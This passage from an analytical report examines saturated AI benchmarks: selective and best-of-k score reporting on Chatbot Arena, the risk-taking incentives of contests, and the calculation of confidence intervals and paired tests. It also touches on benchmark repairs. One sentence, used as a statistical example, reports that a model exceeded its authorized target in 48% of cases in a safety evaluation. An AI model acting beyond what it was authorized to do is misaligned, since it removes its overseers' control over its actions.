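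Other changes matter more. Anthropic turned reasoning off for Claude 4 and on again for Opus 4.6. OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 answers for o1 and over 8 for o3 on AIME, a mathematics contest. Voting can raise the score itself. An average also doesn't show how many setups the developer tried before choosing one to average.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection comes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of its head-to-head comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers could test many anonymous variants of a model at once and publish only the one they preferred. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google between January and March. They couldn't see the private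 variants' scores, so the audit shows that Meta could have selected a lucky score, but not how much it gained.

To measure the possible gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the AI company where several of them worked. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models scored between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

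LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* notes that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the test gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, since each score had a margin of about 20 points, but nobody had claimed that identical copies differ in quality. The test showed that luck alone can move a model past four competitors, and the wide intervals support that reading. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is harder to explain by luck. It is more than twice the standard error of the difference, so one version was probably better at pleasing voters. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, which is reasonable when the differences are real, as this one probably is.

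The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. In one place *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. Its own analysis found that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points. A rough calculation gives a similar gain from luck alone. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 14 points, and much larger gains would require variants that differ in quality.

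Eleven points is still enough to pass several models in a crowded part of the table. LMArena says the bias shrinks to zero as new users vote. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. If the old votes still count, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 2,000 old ones only halves the bias. LMArena also denied any favouritism, saying its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit variants as capacity allowed. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, because Cohere competes on the leaderboard and LMArena runs it.

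This episode shows that large developers test many variants when a leaderboard lets them. It can't show that saturation makes selection more attractive, because Arena ranks models by votes and has no maximum score. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Choosing a separate model for each benchmark can produce a set of scores that no single model could achieve.

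### Whether readers discount

The eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed all distrusted leaderboards, which seems to contradict the premise that readers take scores at face value. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this distrust is. Sadeghi and colleagues call for studies that track how seeing a leaderboard changes which models people actually choose.

Distrust also doesn't correct a ranking. If a reader takes one point off every score, the order stays the same. To correct the order, the reader would need to know how many runs and settings each developer tried, which developers rarely publish. Even a reader who knows about best-of-k reporting may therefore have nothing better to go on than the published first place. The premise is more plausible as the weaker claim that readers can't discount scores selectively than as the claim that they are naive.

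### Taking more risk

Because a ranking depends only on the order of scores, a trailing developer can also come first more often by making its score more variable, even if its expected score stays the same. Suppose a model is truly one point behind the leader, and the difference between their measured scores has a standard deviation of one point. The weaker model then ranks first 16% of the time. If the standard deviation is two points, it ranks first 31% of the time. The developer could increase the standard deviation by publishing a single run instead of an average, or by using an untested training method.

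By the same arithmetic, a clear leader does better with low variance. The extra noise cuts the leader's chance of winning from 84% to 69%, so the leader should average many runs and stick to methods it knows. Best-of-k reporting, by contrast, raises the published number for leaders and followers alike.

Economists have studied this choice in contests where the best performer takes the prize. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) let contestants choose both their effort and how much luck affects their results. In the only equilibrium, they took too much risk and made little effort. Extra effort changes the winner only when the result is close, and close results become rarer as luck grows. With two equal contestants and normally distributed luck, doubling the standard deviation halves how much a little more effort raises the chance of winning. Each still wins half the time,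 so both choose high risk and work less. Of the theoretical results, this comes closest to the conclusion that ranking draws effort away from ability.

The result changes when one contestant is ahead. Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, cites studies in which fund managers and football teams took more risk when they were behind and less when they were ahead. He finds exceptions in his own analysis, because risk also changes how hard each side tries. When the contest is very uneven, more luck can give the weaker side a realistic chance of winning and make both sides work harder. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) shows that two contestants who each think they are the favourite may take less risk than realistic ones would. That could apply to AI developers who are sure of their lead.

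The number of contestants also matters. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, asked whether such contests produce risk-takers if only the winner passes on its strategy. In one of their examples, a safe player always scores 1, while a gambler scores 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. Against one safe player, the gambler wins a third of the time, which is less than an equal share of one half. Against nine safe players, it still wins a third of the time, but an equal share is only a tenth. In large groups, evolution therefore favours whichever strategy has the better chance of an extremely high result. Their findings were weaker when the whole population took part in one contest, a setting closer to a leaderboard.

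On a saturated benchmark, a model that scores 95% under a ceiling of 97% can gain at most two points, however much risk its developer takes. The theory therefore fits Arena, or the race to build the next model, better than it fits a saturated test. Even near the ceiling, though, a small increase in variance can reverse a small gap between models.

Economists also disagree about whether rewarding only the winner is a mistake. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023) finds that giving the whole prize to the top performer produces the most effort, even when contestants can choose how much risk to take. The paper compares ways of dividing a prize, while Hvide's result is about the damage done by risk-taking under a given prize, so the two findings are compatible. But the paper's finding counts against the idea that spreading the rewards over more ranks would make developers work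 harder on ability.

### What rivals can do to each other

On an ordinary benchmark, each model answers the questions alone, so a competitor can't lower another model's measured score, and adding a third model never changes the order of the first two. Arena, however, scores models from votes between pairs of them. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that including or excluding one family of models can move another model by one to four places among the remaining ones. Adding ten copies of a carefully chosen model moved one contestant from 19th place to 4th. Hays and colleagues found that a new entry has only a small effect on other models, which shrinks as votes accumulate, but they assume that a single scale of quality explains all votes. In their analysis, submitting copies helps mainly because each copy is another chance to reach first place by luck.

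Even though models are scored separately, one developer's reporting can lower another's rank. Suppose two models are equally good on a benchmark's questions, and one developer publishes a single run while the other publishes the best of five. Each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest, so the developer with five runs comes first five times out of six, ignoring ties. If the first developer also makes five runs and publishes the best, the odds are even again, but both published scores are too high and both developers have paid for four extra runs. A developer that reports a single run while others report their best of several is at a disadvantage, so each has a reason to report its best run even if all would prefer a rule that bound everyone.

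A developer can directly affect how a competitor looks in one place, the comparison table that accompanies its own release. The documented problem with these tables is that settings don't match, which is less serious than running rivals' models under weaker settings. In the SWE-bench Verified table that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6, only the figures for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came from matching setups. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it charted AIME results with and without tools together, and a footnote warned against comparing them directly.

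Neither case shows that a developer handicapped a rival. If a table copies the rival's published figure, the rival chose the settings and probably chose good ones. It is reasonable to suspect handicapping when developers rerun competitors' models themselves, but nobody seems to have checked systematically how often they do so or whether those reruns score lower than independent ones.

### What outside checks can detect

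If developers inflated their scores a lot, independent testers would get lower ones. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with published scores for the best available model from each of eight developers. The published scores differed from its own by −2.7 to +2.8 points, and no difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

The check rules out large inflation but is too imprecise to detect best-of-five reporting. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and for Mistral, Epoch AI used another tester's result that the company had endorsed. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. Epoch AI's standard errors make that average uncertain by about one point in either direction. On a 198-question test at a score of 85%, the best of five runs would add about two points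 if run-to-run noise made up half the variance. The data are compatible with an increase of that size and with no inflation. A more precise test was possible because both sides used the same questions, so much of the error should cancel.

GPQA Diamond also gives developers relatively few choices about how to run the test. On coding benchmarks, where they also choose a scaffold, some outside results have been much lower than the developers' own. Reiter (2025) says that Alejandro Cuadron reran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a far lower score than OpenAI had published. Reiter says OpenAI's changes to the test were perhaps justifiable but made comparisons with other systems meaningless. *GardenBench* (2026) also notes that outside researchers have measured lower scores than developers reported on certain benchmarks.

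Ho and colleagues tested for this in another way, by estimating models' capabilities once from nine benchmarks that AI companies seemed to have optimised for and once from ten others. The first set gave estimates only 0.12 units higher, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This too is evidence against large distortions. But the ten best models in late 2025 were within 0.2 units of each other, so a 0.12-unit effect could change their order.

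Older research on reusing test sets offers similarly limited reassurance. In 2015, Blum and Hardt showed that a contestant could climb a leaderboard by submitting random guesses and combining the lucky ones. They proposed a defence that updates a contestant's published score only after a clear improvement. Studies of test reuse in practice found less damage than this attack suggests. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new versions of two famous, long-reused image tests. Accuracy fell, in most cases by several points or more, but models that did better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones too. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in more than a hundred machine-learning competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting. However, the models in these studies often differed by several points, so their general order could hold even if the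 order of closely matched models changed.

### Whether effort shifts

Running a 500-item benchmark five times costs very little compared with training a leading model, so a developer can report favourably without giving up any research. But the returns diminish sharply. At a score of 95%, running the benchmark 50 times instead of five would raise the gain from 0.18 logits to about 0.4, at ten times the cost. Improvements in ability also raise scores on other benchmarks and benefit paying users.

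Best-of-k reporting doesn't make a ranking noisier if every developer uses the same number of runs. The best of five runs varies only about two thirds as much as a single run, although an average of five would vary less still. If the models' scores varied by about the same amount between runs and every developer published the best of five, the scores would all be too high, but the order would be somewhat more reliable than with one run each. Ability would therefore count for slightly more. Most of the harm comes from developers making different numbers of attempts and not saying how many. Hvide's result, in which contestants stop trying because luck decides too much, applies to risk-taking, not to best-of-k reporting.

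Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate six AI developers, an evaluator, funders, customers, a regulator and the press. Funders give more to developers with higher scores. Each developer's published score is always its best so far. Over 40 rounds on one benchmark, that publishing rule alone would raise a developer's score by about 2.2 standard errors even if the developer never improved. In the simulation, scores diverge from customers' experience when benchmarks reward different abilities from the ones customers need and developers learn that training for the benchmark brings faster returns. Keeping the questions private narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues call the simulation a source of hypotheses. It assumes that money follows scores and that developers publish their best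 result, so it can show that the argument is coherent but not that real developers have moved effort away from improving ability.

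## How confidence intervals are calculated, reported and misread

Readers need an estimate of the error in benchmark scores to judge whether to discount a narrow lead. The usual estimate is a 95% confidence interval beside each score, calculated as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended this to AI developers when most of them published no intervals for question-and-answer benchmarks. The method works well for a middling score on a large benchmark, but it becomes unreliable near the maximum score and is poorly suited to comparing two models that answered the same questions.

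### Scores near 100%

The simple standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero when p is 1. A model that answers every question correctly therefore gets an interval from 100% to 100%, whether the test has 198 questions, like GPQA Diamond, or only 20. With two wrong answers out of 198, the interval runs from 97.6% to 100.4%, which includes impossible scores.

Both faults arise because the formula uses the measured score to work out how much scores vary. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. It contains every true value p₀ that satisfies

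|p − p₀| ≤ z · √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n ), with z = 1.96

so the standard error is the one that p₀ itself would produce. Solving for p₀ gives the two ends of the interval:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For a model that passes 188 of 198 items, p is 0.9495. The first two terms add up to 0.9592, the term after the ± is 0.0320, and the divisor is 1.0194. The interval runs from 91.0% to 97.2%, about four points below the score and just over two above it. It is lopsided because scores vary more when the true value is lower, so a true value of 91% is more likely than one of 99% to produce a score of 94.9% by luck.

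| Items passed | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 188 of 198 | 91.9% to 98.0% | 91.0% to 97.2% |
| 495 of 500 | 98.1% to 99.9% | 97.7% to 99.6% |
| 198 of 198 | 100% to 100% | 98.1% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

A failure rate of zero has the same problem. When it announced GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in a new safety evaluation, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. Zero failures in 100 cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.4%. With either sample size, the fall from 48% is far too large to be luck, but a result of 0% doesn't mean the model never goes beyond its target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions in an update that an absence of observed failures does not establish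 reliability across settings.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the simple interval fails to contain the true accuracy. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, says that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve.) They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0% and 100% and simulated 200 tests of each at four sizes, from 3 questions to 100. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than they should. Wilson intervals did well, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating every true accuracy as equally likely.

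The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over models of every ability, and it is larger for models near the ceiling. For a model with a true score of 98%, simple intervals from 100-question tests contain the true score only about 87% of the time, because 13% of such tests produce a perfect score. A larger test may not help. With 500 questions and a true score of 99%, the simple interval again contains the true score about 87% of the time, compared with about 96% for the Wilson interval. Near the ceiling, the number of failures matters more than the number of questions, and the five failures expected in this example are too few for the bell curve to be a good approximation. Bowyer and colleagues warn about simple intervals on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. That threshold is too low for saturated benchmarks, but they also recommend the better methods for tests of every size, since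 these take almost no computation.

### Questions that come in groups

All of these intervals assume that items are independent. Many benchmarks break that assumption by asking several questions about one passage or by translating one question into several languages. A model that misreads a passage may fail every question about it.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists already used. It adds up how far the scores within each group depart from the average in the same direction:

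SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same group. If results within a group are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the simple standard error is about right. If results within a group are always identical, each group counts as a single observation.

Miller calculated the simple and clustered errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the simple one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the simple one, so the 2,500 items measured ability about as precisely as 700 independent ones would. On the reading test RACE-H, the clustered error was only 10% larger.

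Repeated answers to one item also form a group. A tester who runs 500 items five times has 2,500 answers, but treating them as 2,500 independent items would make the interval too narrow. The correct method is to average the five answers to each item, then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages.

Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups to be reliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on them were still too narrow on small tests, and only intervals from a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping contained the true value as often as they should. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from only 12 software projects, so a standard error clustered by project would be rather uncertain.

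### Comparing two models on the same questions

For a ranking, the error that matters is the error in the difference between two scores. When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends working with the difference on each question. This is equivalent to

SE(difference) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' results. The more they find the same questions hard, the smaller the error becomes.

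Suppose one model passes 480 of 500 items and another passes 476. Both fail the same 16 items, and they disagree on 12, of which the first model passes 8 and the second passes 4. The first model leads by 0.8 points. If the models had answered different items, the standard error of that lead would be 1.3 points. Because they answered the same items and their item scores are correlated (r = 0.72), the paired standard error is 0.7 points.

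With so few disagreements, an exact calculation is safer than one based on a bell curve. McNemar's test uses only the 12 items on which the models disagree, because the other 488 don't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of at least 8 heads in 12 tosses is 794/4,096, or 19.4%. Doubling this to allow for a lopsided result in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.39. Equally good models would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about 39% of the time, so the lead is very weak evidence that one model is better. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If the true disagreement rates matched those in this example, a benchmark would need about 2,900 items to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

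The same calculation sets a minimum for any lead. The most convincing way to lead by five items is to win all five disagreements, and the p-value is then 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. With six it is 0.031. Any further disagreements, split evenly, only make the evidence weaker. In a comparison of one run each, then, no lead of fewer than six items can be significant by this test. Six items are 1.2 points on a 500-item benchmark and 3.0 points on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. The required lead is usually larger, because models rarely disagree in only one direction:

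| Items on which the models disagree | Smallest significant lead (items) | On 500 items (points) | On 198 items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 8 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 12 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| 60 | 18 | 3.6 | 9.1 |

New records on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 had a median gain of four tasks, too few to pass this test on single runs. By the same rule, a practical sign of saturation is that the leading model fails five or fewer items, because even a perfect score in one run would then not be significantly better. The leading model reaches that point at 97.5% on GPQA Diamond and at 99% on a 500-item benchmark.

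The number of items in a benchmark isn't enough to tell whether a model's lead is statistically significant. *Eval-Arena* compared thousands of pairs of models on 17 benchmarks. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, the smallest significant gap was 4.9 points, or eight problems, but some gaps as large as 9.8 points were not significant. On MMLU, with 14,042 questions, the dividing line between significant and non-significant gaps was much sharper, at just under one point.

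The six-item rule depends on the exact test. A lead of 4 to 0 would pass a bell-curve version of the same comparison, even though four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. If each model answers every item many times, a lead can come from small differences in pass rates and total less than six items. But at least six items must still differ in the usual test on item averages, which randomly swaps the two models' results on each item.

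### Overlapping intervals

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, though people often read overlap as a tie. If the scores are independent and have equal standard errors, the intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.77. A paired analysis, which compares the models question by question, lowers that threshold further.

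Suppose a model passes 480 of 500 items and a rival passes 470. Their Wilson intervals are 93.9% to 97.4% and 91.6% to 95.8%, which overlap by almost two points. If the models disagree on 14 items and the first passes 12 of them, a paired test gives a p-value of 0.013, which is good evidence that the first model is better despite the overlap.

Arena gives every model a unique raw rank based on its score, plus a rank spread based on how its confidence interval overlaps with those of other models. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above its lower end. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is an even looser test than whether their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose three models score 1,510 ± 5, 1,503 ± 10 and 1,498 ±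 5. The first model's interval lies entirely above the third's. But the second model's wide interval overlaps both, giving the first model a spread of 1 to 2 and the third a spread of 2 to 3, so Arena counts them as tied. Readers who want to know whether one Arena model beats another should compare the two scores and their margins and ignore the spreads.

### Many pairs at once

Comparing all the models on a leaderboard creates the opposite risk of finding differences that aren't real. Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and their errors were independent, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one pair looked significantly different. Anyone who picks out the biggest gap in the table and tests only that one will often mistake noise for a real difference.

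The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. In Holm's method, the analyst sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer and so on, and stops at the first result that is not below 0.05. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library that applies this method and also computes Wilson intervals, McNemar's test and clustered errors from a table of each model's result on each item. The paper reanalyses the MMLU scores of nine models from Meta's report on Llama 3. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant.

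Chandrahas hopes such checks will reveal how many leaderboard differences are noise, but this example is a mild one. The three gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, each slightly more than two standard errors, so each would count as significant by itself. Because only overall scores were public, Chandrahas had to compare the models as if they had answered different questions, and acknowledges that a paired test could only have reduced the number of doubtful gaps. All three differences may well be real. The correction is appropriate for someone reading the whole ranking, but someone who had decided in advance to compare two particular models doesn't need it.

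### What the interval leaves out

A 95% confidence interval accounts only for the sources of error in its formula. If 15 of a benchmark's 500 answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. The Wilson interval for that score runs from 95.1% to 98.2%, which excludes the model's true accuracy of 100%. Contamination inflates the score instead, and the formula still gives a narrow interval around a score that the model could not repeat on new questions.

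Evaluation settings are the largest omission when another AI model grades the answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of an average score into parts, which in simplified form are

Var(score) = σ²(items)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(judges)/M + …

for N items, V versions of the prompt and M judges (the models that do the grading). Most evaluators use one prompt and one judge, so V and M are 1, and those two terms stay the same however many items they add. Messing showed the effect with 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches that AI judges scored in place of human voters. The target was the average verdict over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 matches per model, nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained it only 78% of the time, a worse rate than with 100 matches. The extra data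 had narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites Messing as finding that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. The current version of Messing's paper puts this at 53% to 70%, so the full standard error is two to three times the usual one. But this figure comes from two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, and in the safety data, disagreement involving the three judges made up 73% of the variance. It would be a mistake to apply the figure to benchmarks with a fixed answer key. On MMLU, Messing found that the choice of items accounted for about 80% of the variance and the prompt for 2.7%.

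The prompt's 2.7% share of the variance depends on which prompts count as reasonable. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. Messing had also tried a fifth, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before the answer. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. Messing had good reason to exclude this prompt, but a tester who left out the same instruction and marked the cut-off replies wrong would publish a badly wrong score with an interval of normal width.

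### Whether a fixed benchmark needs sampling error

One reasonable objection is that the interval should not include question-sampling noise at all, because the benchmark's makers wrote and selected its items deliberately rather than drawing them at random from a larger pool. The pool in Miller's theory is, in the paper's words, "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". On this view, since every model answers the same items, a model that passes more of them on average over many runs is better at that benchmark, and there is nothing else to estimate.

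For a claim about the benchmark itself, it is correct to treat the questions as fixed, so the only error is run-to-run noise. For example, a trader who holds the Kalshi contract on LiveBench cares only about the LiveBench score. Estimating the noise takes at least two runs per question, because a single run can't show which results would change on a rerun.

Two equal scores can have different errors. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the institute's guidance on statistical models, describes a set of models that averaged about 83% on both a task of word problems about simple tables and a task of judging whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models' results on the table task varied less between runs of the same problem but more from one problem to another. The table score is therefore a more precise measure of performance on the exact questions tested,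 while the logic score gives a more precise estimate of performance on new questions for the same number of questions tested.

Most readers need results that hold for new tasks. A buyer's tasks probably differ from the benchmark's by more than a random redraw of the items would, so the ordinary confidence interval is best read as the minimum uncertainty in a claim about other tasks. Therefore, the lack of random sampling in the benchmark is not a reason to dismiss the interval.

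Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows how much confidence intervals depend on which sources of variation they include. The data cover 17 models, six scaffolds and 22,198 attempts at the benchmark's 89 tasks. The leaderboard's own intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also included variation from the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Overlap doesn't prove a tie, but the variation between scaffolds is large enough to make the order of most of these pairs uncertain. Messing estimates that a model's score shifts by about 3.5 points, relative to other models, from one scaffold to another. A lead measured with one scaffold would therefore have to be almost ten points to hold reliably with others, even with unlimited tasks. A company that will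 use the same scaffold as the leaderboard can ignore this source of variation.

### What evaluators and developers publish

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and eight times on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. The error bars on its main chart show plus or minus one standard error. That range contains the true value about 68% of the time, so a reader who takes it for a 95% interval will think the scores are twice as precise as they are. The bars include question-sampling noise. Epoch AI measured an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on GPQA Diamond, with an error of three points, whereas run-to-run noise alone would come to less than one point over 16 runs. Anthropic had reported 65% for the same model. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings, which no error bar from either organization would have covered.

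Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the number of items and repeats for each of the nine evaluations in version 5.0 of its index, which is enough for a rough estimate of the index's standard error. If a model scores 60% on every part, and run-to-run noise makes up between a quarter and a half of the variance of a single run, eight of the nine evaluations give the index a standard error of about 1.2 to 1.4 points. The ninth, AA-Briefcase, is left out because it uses ratings from paired comparisons, which don't fit the formula. Nearly all of the error comes from four tests with between 40 and 132 tasks each, which together make up half of the index. Even if comparing two models on the same tasks cancelled half of the variance in the difference between their scores, that difference would still have a standard error of about 1.2 to 1.4 points, which is larger than a one-point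 lead like the one that Le Monde Informatique's barometer singled out.

Messing found that SWE-bench and Tau-bench report scores without intervals, while MLE-bench, PaperBench and the testing company Vals.ai report only the error from repeated runs. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also calculated intervals by resampling attempts at the same problems, and warned that this could make them too narrow. None of the ten benchmarks in Messing's survey separated out the effect of the prompt or temperature.

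OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra said "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", according to Fortune (2026). Much of the best effort level's advantage is presumably real, since models usually do better with more reasoning. But when several levels have similar scores, the highest is also partly luck, and an ordinary confidence interval around it would be centred too high. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the model's system card how it ran its evaluations.

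The coding scores in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 are averages over five trials at maximum effort unless otherwise noted, according to a summary by Digital Applied (2026). The rivals' scores come from their own system cards, so readers can't make a paired comparison, which requires every model's result on every item. They have to use the larger unpaired error, and they can't tell how much the settings differed.

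*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt. Where outside testers and developers had both reported on the same combination, the outside testers' records were somewhat more complete. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had published scores on the same metric, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of groups. These groups are a small and probably unusual part of the data, but a disagreement of that size would exceed the standard error of most benchmarks with 500 items.

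NIST has begun to address this in two voluntary guidance documents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). In separate guidance on statistical models, NIST asks evaluators to state whether a score applies only to the fixed benchmark or to the wider universe of questions, which would resolve much of the argument about sampling error.

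In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* for outside evaluators. It advises them to check whether a benchmark is saturated before choosing it for leading models, and to use a power analysis, which estimates how large a difference the available items could detect. It does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it will know that a test is too small to separate two models but will find no advice on how to rank them.

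## How saturated benchmarks are repaired, replaced and retired

When a benchmark can no longer separate the leading models, a better confidence interval only shows more clearly that they are tied, so someone has to change the test. Maintainers can fix or remove items, developers can stop reporting the benchmark, and the publisher of a composite index can replace it with another. A benchmark or item is retired when people stop using it to compare current models, though they may still run it for other reasons.

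### Removing and repairing items

For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed 8 of the benchmark's 74 tasks and fixed 19. They call a task saturated when every model of the latest generation solves it five times out of five, and they removed two tasks for that reason. Of the other six, two had public solutions, two led models to refuse, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

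Removing tasks that every model passes widens the gaps between scores but adds no evidence about which model is better. The earlier pair of models pass 480 and 476 of 500 tasks. If every model on the leaderboard passes the same 400 tasks and the maintainers remove them, the two models score 80% and 76%, and the lead grows from 0.8 points to 4. But the standard error of the lead also grows fivefold. The models still disagree on the same 12 tasks, 8 to 4, so McNemar's test still gives a p-value of 0.39. The main benefit of removing the tasks is that each run uses fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and testers can use the saved tokens on harder tasks. One leaderboard run of Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 used 6.5 billion tokens.

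Removing tasks for other reasons can change the ranking. If one model refuses a task that its rival solves, removing it erases the rival's advantage on that task, which is worth 1.5 points with 66 tasks left.

Testers can tell from Terminal-Bench's version numbers what to do with old results. A change in the first number means the tasks or the agents' environment changed, so testers must rerun every model. A change in the second means only the grading changed, so they can regrade saved work. After a change in the third, old scores remain valid. Version 4.1, for example, kept the 66 tasks but corrected grading programs that had rejected valid solutions. Artificial Analysis regraded its saved attempts without rerunning any agent, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

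Repairs can raise scores a lot without changing the order much. In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine of them needed fixing because outside software or data had changed since the benchmark's release. In another, the instructions called for a query in one database language, but the tests checked for a different one. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, report that the fixes raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points and that the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.958. They call the ranking stable, which is fair for the table as a whole, but a correlation that high still allows a typical move of one or two places, enough to change which agent comes first.

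Version 3.0 introduced much harder tasks, and Terminal-Bench published results on both versions for six models.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. Unlike removing easy tasks, this adds evidence, because the gap also grew from 0.8 standard errors to 1.7 by the simple formula for single runs. Repeated runs and a paired comparison would raise both figures.

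### OpenAI's two withdrawals

SWE-bench Verified was itself a repair of the original SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that checked each fix with the software project's own tests. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, so software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented those 500 in August 2024.

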